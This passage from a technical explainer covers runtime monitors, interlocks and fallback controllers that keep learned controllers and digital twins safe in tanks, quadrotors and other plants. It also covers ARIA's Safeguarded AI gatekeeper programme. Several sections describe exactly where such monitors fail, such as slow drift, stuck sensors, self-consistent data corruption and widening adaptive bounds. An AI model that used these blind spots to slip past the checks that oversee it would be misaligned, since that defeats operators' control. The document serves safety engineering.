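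A chi-squared test combines several sensors into one number, rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the list of residuals and Σ describes how much they normally vary, both individually and together. With a single sensor it is equivalent to a fixed threshold, but it is more useful when the residuals of several sensors are correlated. Suppose the residuals of two sensors each have a standard deviation of 10 millimetres and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both sensors read 20 millimetres too high, the statistic is 4.2. If one reads 20 too high and the other 20 too low, it is 80. A threshold of 11.8, which gives one false alarm in 370 samples, therefore trips only when the sensors disagree. A fixed 30-millimetre threshold on each sensor would not trip in either case.

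The table shows the average number of samples each of the three tests takes to raise an alarm after a constant error begins. All three have the same false-alarm rate, again with independent, normally distributed noise of 10 millimetres. The chi-squared column is for two unrelated sensors, only one of which has the error.

| Constant error | Fixed threshold | Chi-squared | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
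| None (false alarm) | 370 | 370 | 370 |
| 5 mm | 155 | 202 | 35 |
| 10 mm | 44 | 67 | 10 |
| 20 mm | 6.3 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 30 mm | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

CUSUM detects small, persistent errors much faster than the fixed threshold does, which is the purpose *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) gives for it. It is slightly slower on large errors, and a single residual of 50 millimetres would not trip it if its total had been at zero. Since the safety argument depends on limiting the error at every step, an interlock that uses CUSUM also needs a fixed threshold. Running both tests produces more false alarms than running either alone.

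*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) studies a compromise that adds up the chi-squared statistic over several recent samples. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) lists several other tests, including one that gives recent residuals more weight than old ones.

Real residuals are rarely normally distributed. In a simulation by SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, strongly skewed data cut the average run length of a CUSUM test from 370 samples to 161, so false alarms were 2.3 times as frequent as the design assumed.

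### Spurious trips

By definition, 1% of errors in normal running exceed a 99th-percentile threshold. A monitor that tests once a second makes 86,400 tests a day, so about 864 errors would exceed the threshold each day with nothing wrong, which is more often than any plant could shut down.

Raising the threshold is one remedy. Limiting spurious trips to one a year would require a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 31.5 million per test. If the noise is normally distributed, the threshold would be about 5.5 standard deviations, or 55 millimetres in the example above. Engineers would need years of records to confirm that errors that large are so rare.

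Another remedy is to require several exceedances in a row before tripping. If the errors are independent, each additional exceedance required makes a spurious trip a hundred times rarer.

| Exceedances in a row | Spurious trips in normal running | Minimum added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 864 a day | none |
| 2 | about 9 a day | 1 second |
| 3 | one every 12 days | 2 seconds |
| 4 | one every 3 years | 3 seconds |

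However, errors are seldom independent from one second to the next. A twin that underestimates the inflow now will probably still underestimate it a second later. If each exceedance has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, the 864 exceedances fall into about 173 episodes a day. About 88 of those last four seconds or longer, so the rule would cause about 88 spurious trips a day instead of one in three years. Engineers have to count the runs of exceedances in real plant records, because the 99th percentile alone does not determine how long they last.

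The effect of the delay depends on the plant. If a level rises 20 millimetres a minute, it rises 1 millimetre in three extra seconds. The 5-metre tank in the previous section is compared with its model once per step, and its level can rise 0.15 metres per step when the model is wrong. In three extra steps it can rise 0.45 metres, almost all of the 0.48-metre margin for closing the valve. A persistence rule can also miss an intermittent fault, since an error that exceeds the threshold only at every other sample never exceeds it twice in a row.

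Repeatedly testing whether the model is still good causes a similar problem. If each test is right 99 percent of the time, at least one will almost certainly be wrong during the day. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that scores each forecast against the outcome and calculates a range for the model's true average score. With a chosen probability, the range contains that average at every moment of the run.

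The monitor was tested on eight small benchmark systems, using models whose probabilities had been deliberately distorted. When the distortion was severe, the monitor detected that the model was worse than the true one after about 29 to 52 observations on average. When it was mild, the monitor needed 71 to 105 observations on five systems and gave no result within 1,000 on the other three. The score is an average since monitoring began, so after a year of good forecasts it would be slow to reveal a new fault.

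### BALLAST: forecasting the effect of a network change

BALLAST, the system that changes network addresses inside a water-treatment plant to confuse intruders, uses its twin both before and after each change. The learning agent proposes how long to wait before the next change and how to shuffle the addresses. The twin, a neural network, takes the last 50 seconds of plant data and forecasts the next ten seconds. A software shield then blocks the proposal if the forecast comes too close to a limit. After the agent was trained, the shield blocked about one in ten of its proposals.

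Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues trained the twin on five days of records from a water-treatment testbed and measured its errors on the following 18 hours. The 99th-percentile error was 0.038 of the permitted range, or 11.4 millimetres for the tank whose level should stay between 500 and 800 millimetres. They report this figure next to a typical error of 0.012 for one-second forecasts, and do not make clear whether the 0.038 covers the full ten seconds. If it also covers only one second, errors in the forecasts that the shield uses could be larger.

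Forecast errors above the margin matter less here than in a monitor that tests every second. BALLAST makes about 22 changes an hour, or 540 a day, so roughly five such errors would occur each day for each quantity. The extra guard band of 30 millimetres may cover them.

The shield also rejects forecasts that are physically impossible. A tank can rise no faster than its inlet can fill it and fall no faster than its outlet can drain it. Suppose the tank has a base of 2 square metres and the inlet delivers at most its nominal 2.5 cubic metres an hour. The level can then rise only 3.5 millimetres in ten seconds. The shield would reject a forecast of a 20-millimetre rise in that time, even if the predicted level were well inside the permitted range. The likely cause of such a forecast is corrupted data or a network extrapolating badly.

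The researchers tested BALLAST in 50 simulated half-hour runs for each configuration. They counted a violation when the level in either of two tanks, or the acidity of the water, was out of range for two consecutive one-second samples.

| Configuration | Violations in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 0 |
| Without the shield | 8 |
| Twin trained without a mass-conservation rule | 2 |
| Smaller, one-layer twin | 1 |
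| Twin's pump efficiency wrong by 5 percent | 0 |
| Twin's pump efficiency wrong by 10 percent | 1 |
| Twin's valve friction wrong by 15 percent | 3 |
| Several such errors combined | 5 |

Without the shield, the agent still received a summary of the twin's forecast but could ignore it. The forecast therefore contributed to safety mainly by letting the shield block actions.

The twin's own contribution is less certain. A comparable learning system without a twin had five violations, all in acidity, while BALLAST had none. Neither system let a tank level go out of range. This is weak statistical evidence, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance in about 6 percent of such comparisons. The researchers also acknowledge that a network change disturbs the plant for tens of milliseconds, while the tank responds over minutes. A simple rule that allowed changes only when the plant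 was near its target might have worked as well, but they did not test one.

They ran everything in emulation, without physical controllers or industrial network switches. They write that the margin "does not constitute a proof of safety", because a neural network's errors have no firm bound in conditions unlike its training data. They say the margin makes the remaining failures rare, with a probability estimated from past data.

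### When the twin and the sensors share an error

If the sensor is wrong and the twin has learned from it, the residual can stay small while the plant moves towards a limit. Suppose a level sensor's reading drifts by 1 millimetre an hour, and the twin corrects itself every hour by a tenth of the latest residual. The residual levels off at 10 millimetres, because each correction then cancels an hour of drift. The sensor's error keeps growing by 24 millimetres a day, but the residual never trips a 50-millimetre threshold. A CUSUM test with a 5-millimetre allowance would detect a steady residual of 10 millimetres. If the twin corrected itself by half the residual each hour, the residual would settle at 2 millimetres, and the CUSUM test would probably miss it too.

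Researchers can measure this kind of failure in simulation, where they know the true state. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) degrades the sensor data that a building's twin receives, then measures how far the resulting decisions differ from those based on the true state. Engineers at a working plant don't have the true state to compare against, so they need to check the twin using a physical relationship that does not depend on the suspect sensor.

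BALLAST uses the mass balance described earlier, which compares the change in the tank's volume with the flow in minus the flow out. Suppose the level sensor is stuck and the twin's predictions have come to match its reading. The inlet is delivering 2.5 cubic metres an hour and the pump is removing 1.8, so the volume should be growing by 0.7 cubic metres an hour. The sensor shows no growth, and the discrepancy of 0.7 is twice the permitted 0.35, so BALLAST raises an alarm and keeps the current addresses.

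The check is much less sensitive to slow drift. In a tank with a base of 2 square metres, 0.35 cubic metres an hour changes the level by 175 millimetres an hour, so any slower drift passes the check. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest also comparing the level with a running total of the flows, but errors accumulate in that total. If the inflow meter reads 1 percent wrong, the calculated level is off by 300 millimetres after a day, which is the tank's entire permitted range. Operators would therefore have to reset the total regularly.

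Wear in the plant can also look like bad data. The mass-balance check uses the pump's nominal rate of 1.8 cubic metres an hour. If the pump has lost 20 percent of its capacity, the discrepancy is 0.36 cubic metres an hour, just enough to raise an alarm about the sensors. In their drift tests, the researchers changed the twin but not the simulated plant, so they do not know how the check would respond to real wear.

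When a tenth of the digital twin's retraining data was corrupt, the twin approved an unsafe action in 78.5 percent of trials without the checks and 12.1 percent with them. The checks do not cover corruption that keeps levels and flows consistent with each other.

### Bounds from ranked errors

BALLAST's margin comes from sorting past errors and taking a high percentile. Conformal prediction uses nearly the same procedure and states the conditions under which the result can be trusted. Suppose engineers have recorded 19 forecast errors, in millimetres, and sorted them:

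2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 23, 31

They want a bound that has at least a 90 percent chance of covering the next error. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among them. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest recorded error is therefore at least 18 in 20, and that error, 23 millimetres, becomes the bound. In general, for n past errors and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the error at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The errors need not follow a normal distribution. A 99 percent bound requires at least 99 past errors, and with exactly 99 it equals the largest of them.

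The argument assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A plant that drifts away from its calibration data breaks this assumption. Suppose a pump wears until every error is 15 millimetres larger than before. Only errors that used to be 8 millimetres or less would stay within the bound, and 9 of the 19 were that small. A bound meant to hold 90 percent of the time would hold less than half the time, and nothing in the calibration data would reveal the change.

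Even without wear, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, point out that successive states of a control system are not exchangeable. They use adaptive conformal inference, a method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, which adjusts the bound after every observation. If α is the target miss rate and α(t) the setting at step t, then

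α(t + 1) = α(t) + λ(α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the latest error passed the bound and 0 if it did not, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 0.20 and λ at 0.05, each miss lowers the setting by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. After one miss, a setting of 0.20 becomes 0.16, and the bound moves from the 80th percentile of past errors to the 84th. The setting stays level when one observation in five is a miss.

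This keeps the average miss rate close to the target over a long run, even if the plant changes. With these values, the average after T steps is guaranteed to be within 17/T of the target. The guarantee is weak after 100 steps, when it allows a gap of 17 percentage points, but after 1,000 steps it allows only 1.7 points.

Huriot and colleagues used the method to decide when a simulated vehicle should switch from its ordinary controller to a more cautious learned one. A learned function predicts how safe the vehicle will be after an action, and one step later the software compares this score with an updated one. If the predictions have been too optimistic, the software requires a higher predicted score to keep using the ordinary controller. A setting that starts at 0.20 falls to zero after five misses in a row, and the software then switches regardless of the prediction. Five misses could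 be too many for the 5-metre tank, which has a four-step response.

In one simulation with random steering disturbances, the average number of unsafe steps per run, out of about 607, was 4.8 with a fixed threshold and 1.7 with the adaptive rule. In a harder simulation of 1,000 steps, the rule's strictest setting reduced unsafe steps from 140 to 20, but it also reduced the average number of goals the vehicle reached per run from 1.16 to 0.8. Without any safety switch, the vehicle reached 5.9 goals, with 287 unsafe steps. These figures are not collision counts, because the researchers judged whether a step was unsafe using the same learned function whose errors they were trying to correct. They call the guarantee soft because it limits how often the bound fails over time but does not rule out any particular failure.

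An industrial interlock can safely use an adaptive bound to set its safety margin, because larger errors then lead to an earlier handover. Using the same bound as the alarm threshold is unsafe without a fixed ceiling, because larger errors raise the threshold and the monitor gradually stops flagging a failing model. The ceiling should be the ε assumed in the safety argument.

### DEPLOY-RL: testing a controller on a papermaking twin

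Engineers can also use a twin to decide whether a learned controller should run the plant at all. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) do this for a paper machine in *DEPLOY-RL*. Their twin has 18 sensors and 3 actuators, and each run simulates eight hours in one-minute steps. The sheet's weight per unit area must stay within 2 percent of its target and its moisture within 1.5 percent. They checked the twin against production records not used to build it. They also tested the method on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant.

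The method starts by subjecting a finished controller to sensor noise, delays and drift in simulation. Each run gets a score based on how often the controller breaks a limit, how bad its worst results are and how long it takes to recover. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. Conditions in which the controller clearly succeeds or fails provide little information, so the software concentrates on those near the boundary, especially ones likely to occur in the plant. Testing took an average of 152 simulated runs per controller, compared with 280 to 320 for two competing methods.

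A neural network then uses the results to estimate the controller's risk of failure. Because that estimate may be too low, the researchers add a conformal correction, q, calculated from 500 other controllers whose true failure rates they had measured separately. If the estimate plus q is at most 5 percent, the controller may be deployed. If the estimate alone is above 5 percent, the method rejects the controller. If only the sum is above 5 percent, the method abstains and leaves a conventional controller in charge. That may be a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry, or a cautious form of model predictive control.

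The correction can block every deployment. Each of the 500 controllers in the calibration group gets a score, which is 1 minus its estimated risk if it is unsafe and zero if it is safe. No controller can be deployed unless q, the 451st smallest score, is at most 0.05. So if 50 or more unsafe controllers in the group had an estimated risk below 95 percent, the network would be too unreliable to use for approving any new controller.

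Averaged over the two simulated plants, 4.4 percent of the controllers that DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best competing method. DEPLOY-RL also reached a definite decision for 88.6 percent of controllers, compared with 79.8 percent for the competing method. On the papermaking twin alone, its unsafe share was 3.7 percent. Without the option to abstain, its unsafe share across both plants rose to 16.4 percent.

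The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. Under it, at most 10 percent of all candidate controllers will be both unsafe and approved. If the method approved 20 out of 100 candidates, as many as 10 of those 20 could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee.

A conventional controller can also be unsafe. By the same measure, 22.3 percent of PID controllers and 11.2 percent of the cautious predictive controllers were unsafe. The fallback therefore needs its own tests in the conditions where it will take over.

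The guarantee also assumes the plant will meet the same mix of conditions used for calibration, which was 70 percent normal and 30 percent stressful. When the researchers shifted the conditions by 10 percent, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent. With a 30 percent shift it reached 19.4 percent, and repeated recalibration on newer data lowered it only to 9.2 percent. These figures all come from simulation. Jang and colleagues recommend checking the twin against the real plant and first running an approved controller in shadow mode, where it calculates commands but does not send them to the machine.

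## Detecting that the model is wrong: the Berkeley quadrotor experiment

As the tank example showed, the same model error can be harmless in one state of a plant and dangerous in another. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) developed a check that accounts for the state. They tested it in a laboratory on quadrotors (small helicopters with four rotors) that were learning to fly. The check can work on any plant for which engineers can bound the disturbance, meaning any effect on the plant that the model leaves out.

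### Safety as a game

The quadrotor had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. Its model had two state variables, height and vertical speed, and predicted vertical acceleration from thrust and gravity. An unknown disturbance term covered everything else, such as unusual airflow near the floor. For the first flights, the researchers assumed that the disturbance never exceeded 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction, and this bound plays the role of ε.

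To find the safe set, the researchers treated the flight as a game. The controller chooses the thrust to keep the quadrotor away from the floor and ceiling, and an imaginary opponent chooses a disturbance within the bound to make it hit one of them. The safety function V(x) gives the outcome from state x when both play perfectly. It can be measured as the quadrotor's smallest distance from the floor or ceiling during the flight, with negative values for a collision. The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more.

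This way of computing a safe set is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. In a version with discrete time steps, V satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) },

where l(x) is the present distance to the nearest limit, u the command, d the disturbance and x′ the next state. A computer solves the continuous version of this equation on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, but six need a trillion. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly, although it is sometimes possible to split a large system into smaller ones.

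Suppose full thrust can decelerate a falling quadrotor at 6 metres per second squared with no disturbance, but at only 4.5 with the worst disturbance within the bound. In the worst case, a quadrotor falling at 3 metres per second needs 3²/(2 × 4.5) = 1 metre to stop. V is therefore 0.2 metres at a height of 1.2 metres and zero at a height of 1 metre. For the 5-metre tank described earlier, V would be the space left below the limit after a worst-case handover, which is zero when the level is 4.52 metres.

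The learned controller may issue any command while V is above zero. Once V reaches zero, a fallback controller issues the command that raises V most under the worst disturbance. The learned controller regains control as soon as V is positive again, without the manual reset that a trip normally needs.

### When the bound is wrong

If the real disturbance can accelerate the falling quadrotor downward at 3 metres per second squared, full thrust slows it at only 3 metres per second squared. It then needs 1.5 metres to stop, so a fallback that takes over at 1 metre is too late. Fisac and colleagues warn that a bound that fails to cover the real error "can end all safety guarantees". A very wide bound avoids this but shrinks the safe set, which is a considerable drawback in a room 2.8 metres high.

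However, the bound only needs to hold on a single level set, which is the set of all states with the same value of V. Fisac and colleagues proved that if the bound holds at every state where V = α, for some α of at least zero, the fallback controller can keep the quadrotor at or above that value forever. The quadrotor moves continuously, so V cannot drop from above α to below it without passing through α. At that point the real disturbance is within the bound, and the fallback has a command that stops V from falling under any such disturbance.

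Suppose the stronger downward push acts only in the lowest 15 centimetres of the room. Every state with V = 0.2 metres is at least 20 centimetres above the floor, so the bound holds everywhere on that level set. If the fallback takes over there, the quadrotor never enters the disturbed air, but if it takes over only at V = 0, the quadrotor enters that air too fast to stop and hits the floor at about 0.7 metres per second.

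The proof assumes that the fallback takes effect immediately. For a tank whose valve takes four steps to close, the state would have to include how far the valve has closed, which adds a variable to the grid.

### Measuring confidence in the bound

Engineers cannot tell from the theorem which level set to trust, so Fisac and colleagues estimate the disturbance during the flight. They feed the residuals in vertical acceleration to a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from scattered measurements, with more uncertainty farther from them. At each state, the new bound is the range that contains the disturbance with 95 percent probability.

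That probability applies to one state at a time. If the errors at 25 states were independent, the chance that the bound held at all of them would be 28 percent. Neighbouring states usually have similar disturbances, so the true chance is higher, but still below 95 percent.

Computing a new safe set can take seconds or minutes, and the quadrotor flies on the old one in the meantime. Between updates, a Bayesian check uses each new measurement to revise the probability that the old bound is right. Ideally, it would calculate the probability that the bound holds throughout at least one level set between zero and the current value of V. The available software could handle only about 25 states at once, so the researchers also devised a local check of the probability that the bound holds at the current state. If that probability falls below a chosen threshold, the fallback takes over even if V is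 still positive.

For example, a 95 percent bound of ±2 metres per second squared corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.02. If new measurements move the estimated disturbance from zero to 1.5 and the standard deviation stays the same, the probability that the disturbance is within the bound falls to 69 percent. If the threshold for this probability is 80 percent, the fallback would take over even though the estimate is still within the bound. A simple threshold on the residual, set at the bound, would not yet trigger it.

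The local check guarantees only that, at the moment the fallback takes over, V will hold steady or rise with at least the calculated probability. This weaker guarantee does not ensure safety for the rest of the flight, and the researchers call the check a heuristic.

### Three flights

The first flight used the fixed bound of 1.5 and no confidence check. The learned controller started with all its weights at zero, so it commanded no thrust and the quadrotor fell. The fallback applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. For the next few seconds, control switched between the two controllers near the edge of the safe set. This slowed the learning, because the learned controller gained little information while the fallback was flying. After about 40 seconds the quadrotor climbed, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following its target height, which alternated between 1.5 and 0.1 metres.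 The fallback then took over only during steep descents.

The second flight tested the updates. After 10 seconds of flying, the software estimated a new disturbance bound from the data, and about two seconds later it had a new safe set. The set was too large because it was based on so little data. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the new bound, so confidence fell and the fallback repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the ground. Another update, from 20 seconds of data, produced a smaller set, and after that low confidence caused no more interventions.

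For the third flight, the researchers used a lighter quadrotor, widened the bound to 2 metres per second squared and stopped updating it. About 45 seconds in, they switched on a fan on the floor, pointed sideways and slightly up, so its effect was strongest near the ground. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly when it flew without the confidence check. When the check was on, the fallback took over soon after the quadrotor met the disturbed air and kept the quadrotor out of that region for the rest of the flight.

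The fan also broke one of the method's assumptions, that the disturbance is a fixed function of the state. After the fan started, the force at a given height and speed changed. For conditions that change slowly, the researchers suggest giving recent measurements more weight.

The fan test compares one flight with the check and one without, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. The conditions were also favourable, because a motion-capture system measured the quadrotor's position and the quadrotor could escape the disturbance by climbing. A chemical reactor with a fouled cooling jacket may have no undisturbed state to return to, so its fallback may have to work while the disturbance continues.

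### ModelPlex: from a proof to a monitor

Fisac and colleagues estimate how likely the bound is to hold. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, instead gives a yes-or-no answer about each step the plant has just taken. Their 2018 paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, describes the method and extends it to imperfect sensors and actuators.

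Engineers first write a model, α, that contains both the controller's permitted commands and the equations of the plant. With a theorem prover they then prove a statement of the form

A → [α*] S,

which means that if the plant starts in a state that satisfies A, every possible run of the model, however often it repeats, satisfies the safety condition S. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, implies S and remains true after every step of the model. For the tank, the invariant could be that enough room remains for the failsafe.

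The monitor tests whether the model allows any run from the previous measurement to the new one. The prover converts this test into arithmetic before the plant starts, so the computer only has to insert the measurements. Suppose the tank's model allows a rise of 0.08 to 0.12 metres per step with the valve open. A rise from 4.00 to 4.11 metres then passes, and a rise to 4.15 fails. In this simple case, the test is a threshold on the residual, but the proof establishes which quantities to compare and what the result means for safety.

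| Result | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The invariant still holds, so the plant is safe now and will remain safe while later steps fit the model | That the model is accurate, or that the next step will fit it |
| Fail | The model cannot explain this step, so the proof no longer covers the plant | That the plant is in danger, or what caused the mismatch |

The conclusion from a pass requires that the plant started in a state covered by the proof and has passed every check since.

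The chance of recovery depends on what failed. If the learned controller proposes a command that the model does not permit, the monitor can replace it before it reaches the valve, and the safety proof still applies. A mismatch in the plant's behaviour is harder to handle, because the monitor detects it only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback preserves safety if it starts from the last state that passed and the plant then follows the model. In practice, that state is already one step in the past, and the plant has just stopped following the model. As in the tank example, engineers therefore still need margins for detection delay and for larger errors during the response.

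### Monitoring with imperfect sensors

Each reading from a sensor accurate to within 10 millimetres gives a range of possible levels. The extended monitor passes a step if, under the model, some level in the first reading's range can lead to some level in the second reading's range. The requirement on the controller is stricter, since engineers must prove in advance that its commands are safe for every level in the range. A pass therefore implies safety even if the true level took a different path from the one that explains the readings.

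In simulations of a water tank with sensor errors, about 6 percent of the steps that the monitor accepted had departed from the model, and the monitor raised an alarm on about 7 percent of the steps that fit the model. With perfect sensors, it classified every step correctly.

Comparing only two readings at a time can miss slow drift. Suppose the model predicts a constant level and the sensor reads 6.000, 6.015 and 6.030 metres. Each reading is 15 millimetres above the last. Errors of up to 10 millimetres in each reading can explain that difference, so both steps pass. After n steps, the true level could be as much as 2Δ(n + 1) away from the model's prediction, where Δ is the sensor's accuracy. With Δ at 10 millimetres, that is 1.22 metres after 60 steps.

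Mitsch and Platzer solve this by carrying the range of possible levels forward. The first reading puts the level between 5.990 and 6.010 metres, and the second narrows this to between 6.005 and 6.010. The third puts the level at 6.020 or higher, so no constant level fits all three readings and the monitor raises an alarm. The computer needs to store only the current range.

All these results assume that the sensor stays within its stated accuracy. A level sensor stuck at 6.000 metres would pass every check against a model that predicts a constant level, so this monitor, like a digital twin, needs a separate check on the sensor.

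### Several candidate models

With only one model, a monitor can only switch to a fallback when that model fails. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. A controller that learns by trial and error may take only actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates. After each step, the software discards any candidate whose predictions don't match what happened, so the controller can take more actions as wrong models are ruled out. One version chooses safe actions that will help tell the candidates apart.

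On the 5-metre tank, one candidate might allow a rise of at most 0.12 metres per step, and another might allow 0.15 in case a second pump is running. At first, the learned controller must hand over by 4.40 metres, the safe level for the faster rise. If the level then rises too slowly for a second pump to be running, the software discards the 0.15 candidate and raises the handover level to 4.52 metres.

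Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never becomes unsafe if one of the candidate models is accurate. That model must stay accurate throughout, because the software never restores a discarded model. If the second pump is off at first and starts an hour later, neither candidate was accurate, and the handover level is now too high. An accurate candidate would have to allow for the pump to start at any time, so observing an idle pump would not rule it out.

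If observations contradict every candidate model, the list becomes empty. The published basic algorithm allows an action when it is safe under all the models on the list, so an empty list permits every action. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the list always contains an accurate model. An industrial interlock should trip when the list is empty.

In simulations of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front, an unknown factor changed the effect of the accelerator and brakes. The method had no safety violations, and over 1,000 training runs it avoided 204 crashes that occurred with an earlier single-model method. The true factor was among the candidates, so these simulations did not test what happens when every candidate is wrong.

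### Safety estimates from a learned world model

Researchers now also compute safety functions from world models, learned models that predict the consequences of actions, often from camera images. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from digital twins, which are tied to a particular machine or process. It also points out that planning can make a model's errors more dangerous. If a planner compares 100 actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, it tends to pick one for which the prediction is too optimistic.

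A safety function trained on such predictions can also be too optimistic. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, correct for this while the robot is running. The world model predicts the next state as a list of numbers that summarizes the scene. When the next image arrives, the software computes the actual state from it and measures how far off the prediction was. It uses recent errors to set a radius, with the same adaptive conformal method as Huriot and colleagues, and finds the lowest safety value among the states within that radius of the next prediction. If that value is too low, a safe policy takes over. Larger errors widen the radius, which makes the robot more cautious.

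Cao and Bansal first tested their method on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car crashed under two competing methods. One measures whether several learned models disagree, but here they all made the same mistake. The other, by Huriot and colleagues, compares a learned safety score with an updated version of that score, but both versions came from the same wrong model. The error between prediction and observation rose sharply in the slippery zone, and Cao and Bansal's method steered the car away from the obstacle.

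They then tested a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They ran four methods on the same 120 recorded attempts, half of which had originally failed. When the researchers delayed the camera images by ten frames, or two-thirds of a second, the best competing method rescued half as many of the failed attempts as the new one. In a simulated task with a fragile vase, a competing method had fewer failures than the new one after the researchers altered the conditions, but it often stalled without finishing.

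Cao and Bansal say that their method provides no formal safety guarantee. They prove only a loose limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the tomato test, the limit is 45 percent of steps plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with a probability of at least 75 percent. The radius also has a maximum, so the robot stops becoming more cautious once the error passes a certain size. An industrial interlock could trip at that point.

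The error measurement may also underestimate how wrong the world model's prediction was, because the software estimates the actual state partly from that prediction. A tank's level sensor gives a reading that does not depend on the twin, so comparing the reading with the twin's prediction gives an error measurement that is easier to trust.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has a programme built around proofs of this kind. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's original aim, a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Advanced AI would help experts write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a safety requirement, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. It would also search for a proof that the AI system meets the requirement, and a much simpler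 program would check the proof. People would audit the model, because the proof is only as reliable as the model.

The 2024 thesis already included runtime checks that incoming data fit the model, and a backup policy for when the main one fails verification. The backup would perform worse but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, and to help build international agreement on using powerful AI only behind such safeguards.

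ARIA changed course in late 2025. It explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems had improved so quickly that expanding the tools for modelling and proof made more sense than training specialised AI to use them. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to those tools. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

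The new thesis still includes runtime checks as an additional layer of defence. They compare observations with the mathematical model and flag anomalies. For physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a single certificate covering all three. The interlock uses the same arrangement. She lists industrial process control as a possible application.

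### Can a model ever be complete?

An objection to all these proofs is that nobody can show a model of an open environment includes everything that matters. Researchers who use these methods largely accept this. Mitsch and Platzer write that every model of physics differs from reality, and Fisac and colleagues write that no workable model can account for every aspect of a real system. Dalrymple quotes a stronger claim, that "it's not possible to formally specify" what safety means in the real world, and presents the programme as a challenge to that claim.

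One reply is to choose problems where the gaps are likely to be small. Dalrymple prefers applications where scientists already understand the basic processes and the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts. A tank farm fits that description much better than a city street.

Engineers can also make a model less specific. Dalrymple wants models to represent uncertainty even where nobody can assign probabilities, so a model may give only a range for a quantity. If the limit on inflow is the most that a pipe can carry, it covers even unforeseen causes of extra flow through that pipe, but not liquid that arrives by another route, such as a temporary hose.

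Runtime monitoring can also reveal a cause that is missing from the model. The quadrotor's model did not include a fan, but the fan changed the vertical acceleration, which the software was measuring. Monitoring cannot reveal a problem until it affects a measurement. Corrosion in a tank wall may leave the level and flow readings unchanged until the wall gives way, and closing the inlet valve then will not stop the tank from leaking.

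The objection therefore rules out an unconditional proof of safety, but an interlock can rely on a weaker assumption. Engineers need to show that any dangerous departure from the model will appear in the measurements while the failsafe still has time to work. They can't prove this for every environment, but they can support it for a particular tank with pump capacities, sensor tests and valve closing times.

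## Handing over to a certified controller: a microgrid

The failsafe for a small power grid has to be a second controller that is proven to hold the voltage within limits for as long as necessary. Closing the inlet valve makes many tanks safe, but cutting a grid's supply is the failure that its operators want to avoid.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard arrangement for this handover is the Simplex architecture. At each control step, a decision module checks the command that an unverified high-performance controller proposes, and either passes it on or gives control to the verified fallback. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) traces the architecture to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan on upgrading control software safely while it is in use, and to Sha's 2001 article *Using simplicity to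 control complexity*.

The proof for the fallback covers only certain starting states, called the recoverable region. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues give the example of a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. The rover is recoverable if its stopping distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

The safety argument holds for any high-performance controller, including a neural network of any size that keeps learning while it runs, because the decision module blocks any command that would take the plant out of the recoverable region. The argument holds only if the decision module knows the plant's true state and correctly predicts where one more command will take it.

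If the plant's equations and limits are linear, engineers can calculate a fallback and its switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem. There is no direct method for nonlinear plants, according to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). Damare and colleagues use barrier certificates for such plants.

### Barrier certificates

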